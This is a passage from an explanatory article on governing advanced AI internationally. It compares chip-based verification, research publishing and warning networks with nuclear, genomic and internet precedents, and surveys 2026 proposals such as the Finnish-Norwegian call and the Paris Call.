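Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on accounting, which can reveal theft because taking uranium from a store leaves less behind. But a thief can copy a trained AI model and leave the original in place, so comparing opening and closing stocks would not reveal the theft. The copy would fit on a few disks and leave none of the traces that inspectors find when they sample surfaces for uranium.

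Computer chips are a more promising target because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Mauricio Baker studied the verification of nuclear arms control and concluded that checking AI agreements might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips but acknowledge that hidden chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. Such controls also do much less good once somebody has released a trained model.

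The amount of computing that inspectors need to watch may keep shrinking. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, which many more organisations could afford. The IAEA has not had this problem, because the amount of plutonium it treats as enough for a bomb has stayed the same for decades.

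Inspectors who found a data centre would still have to work out what its chips were doing, because the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. In this respect AI resembles biology more than nuclear power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes the biological weapons treaty as a case study of relying too much on states' own reports.

### Publishing results and sharing warnings

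The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, might be a model for public research that competes with a private company. In 1996 its laboratories agreed to publish new DNA sequences within 24 hours. In 1998 a company called Celera set out to finish first and sell access to its data. The public project sped up, and the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. An AI safety project could publish its tests and methods just as quickly, so that no company controlled them. It could not safely publish everything, because a description of how to get round a model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse it. The genome project also didn't restrain Celera, but only gave scientists a free alternative to its data.

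Komaitis (2026) argues in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that AI governance should develop the way internet governance did. No single body runs the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, and other organisations manage names and addresses. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet. Response teams then formed for different networks, sectors and countries, and in 1990 a forum began to connect them. Komaitis wants AI safety institutes to form a similar network, with common methods, so that governments can compare a test in London with one in Nairobi.

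The internet's standards bodies are a weak precedent for restraining anyone. Network owners have a good reason to follow the standards because a network that ignores them can't communicate properly with the others, but a company that skips a safety test may release its model sooner. The response teams are a better precedent because they share warnings about dangers that affect them all. However, a software company can usually fix a fault by sending out an update, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Komaitis acknowledges that AI differs greatly from the internet and that much of AI is controlled by a few companies.

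### Proposals in 2026

Governments held the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The new scientific panel was due to present a preliminary report there, according to *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore. *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Guterres appealed at the meeting for worldwide controls on AI.

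In September the leaders of Finland and Norway went further with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which has 22 initial signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to test advanced models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. By October, Komaitis counted more than 30 supporting countries. Neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading developers are based, was an initial signatory.

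The Finnish and Norwegian text names no past institution as a model, but other supporters of international control do. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), published four days earlier, cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to lead the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Guterres has cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. These fields have had real successes, but also failures such as North Korea's bomb and the unequal supply of COVID-19 vaccines, so they give no general reason for confidence.

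The Beijing-based World Internet Conference recommends a system centred on the UN and draws on the IAEA, the IPCC, the World Trade Organization and the WHO. It credits the World Trade Organization with a binding way to settle disputes. But the United States has undermined that dispute process by blocking the appointment of judges, and a new institution that copied the written rules would need to stop a powerful member from doing the same.

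On 9 November, governments and AI companies agreed to the Paris Call. They promised to check whether the strongest models have dangerous abilities and to alert one another to serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). Six countries and ten companies signed, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Sharing warnings resembles the work of the internet's response teams, but the pledges give no one inspection powers like the IAEA's. Two weeks later, Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework within a year.

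### Private developers and the speed of change

Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, but private companies lead the development of AI. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that these companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so each government would also need laws to make its own companies comply.

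The institute that inspects American nuclear power plants may be a closer precedent than the IAEA because it deals with private companies. AI also meets one of the conditions that helped the institute, since only a few companies develop the most advanced models. But the institute worked alongside a government regulator that could close a plant, and AI companies that inspected one another would need similar backing. Hatz found that research on domestic regulation was fairly optimistic, perhaps because national governments already have authority over the companies they regulate. One proposal would require AI developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below agreed limits, as nuclear regulators require of power plants.

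The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first atomic bombs. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA's board took another six years to approve the Additional Protocol. An AI body that moved at that pace would be writing rules for obsolete systems. It could copy the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten limits without a new treaty. But those members could measure the chemicals they were limiting, while AI researchers have not agreed on an equally clear measure of danger.

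A crisis can make governments move faster. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in work that Hatz reviews, found that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered proposals for atomic energy that would normally have seemed extreme. International control still failed. A serious AI accident could create a similar opportunity, and governments would be more likely to use it well if they had already tested ways to count chips and check what developers were doing with them.
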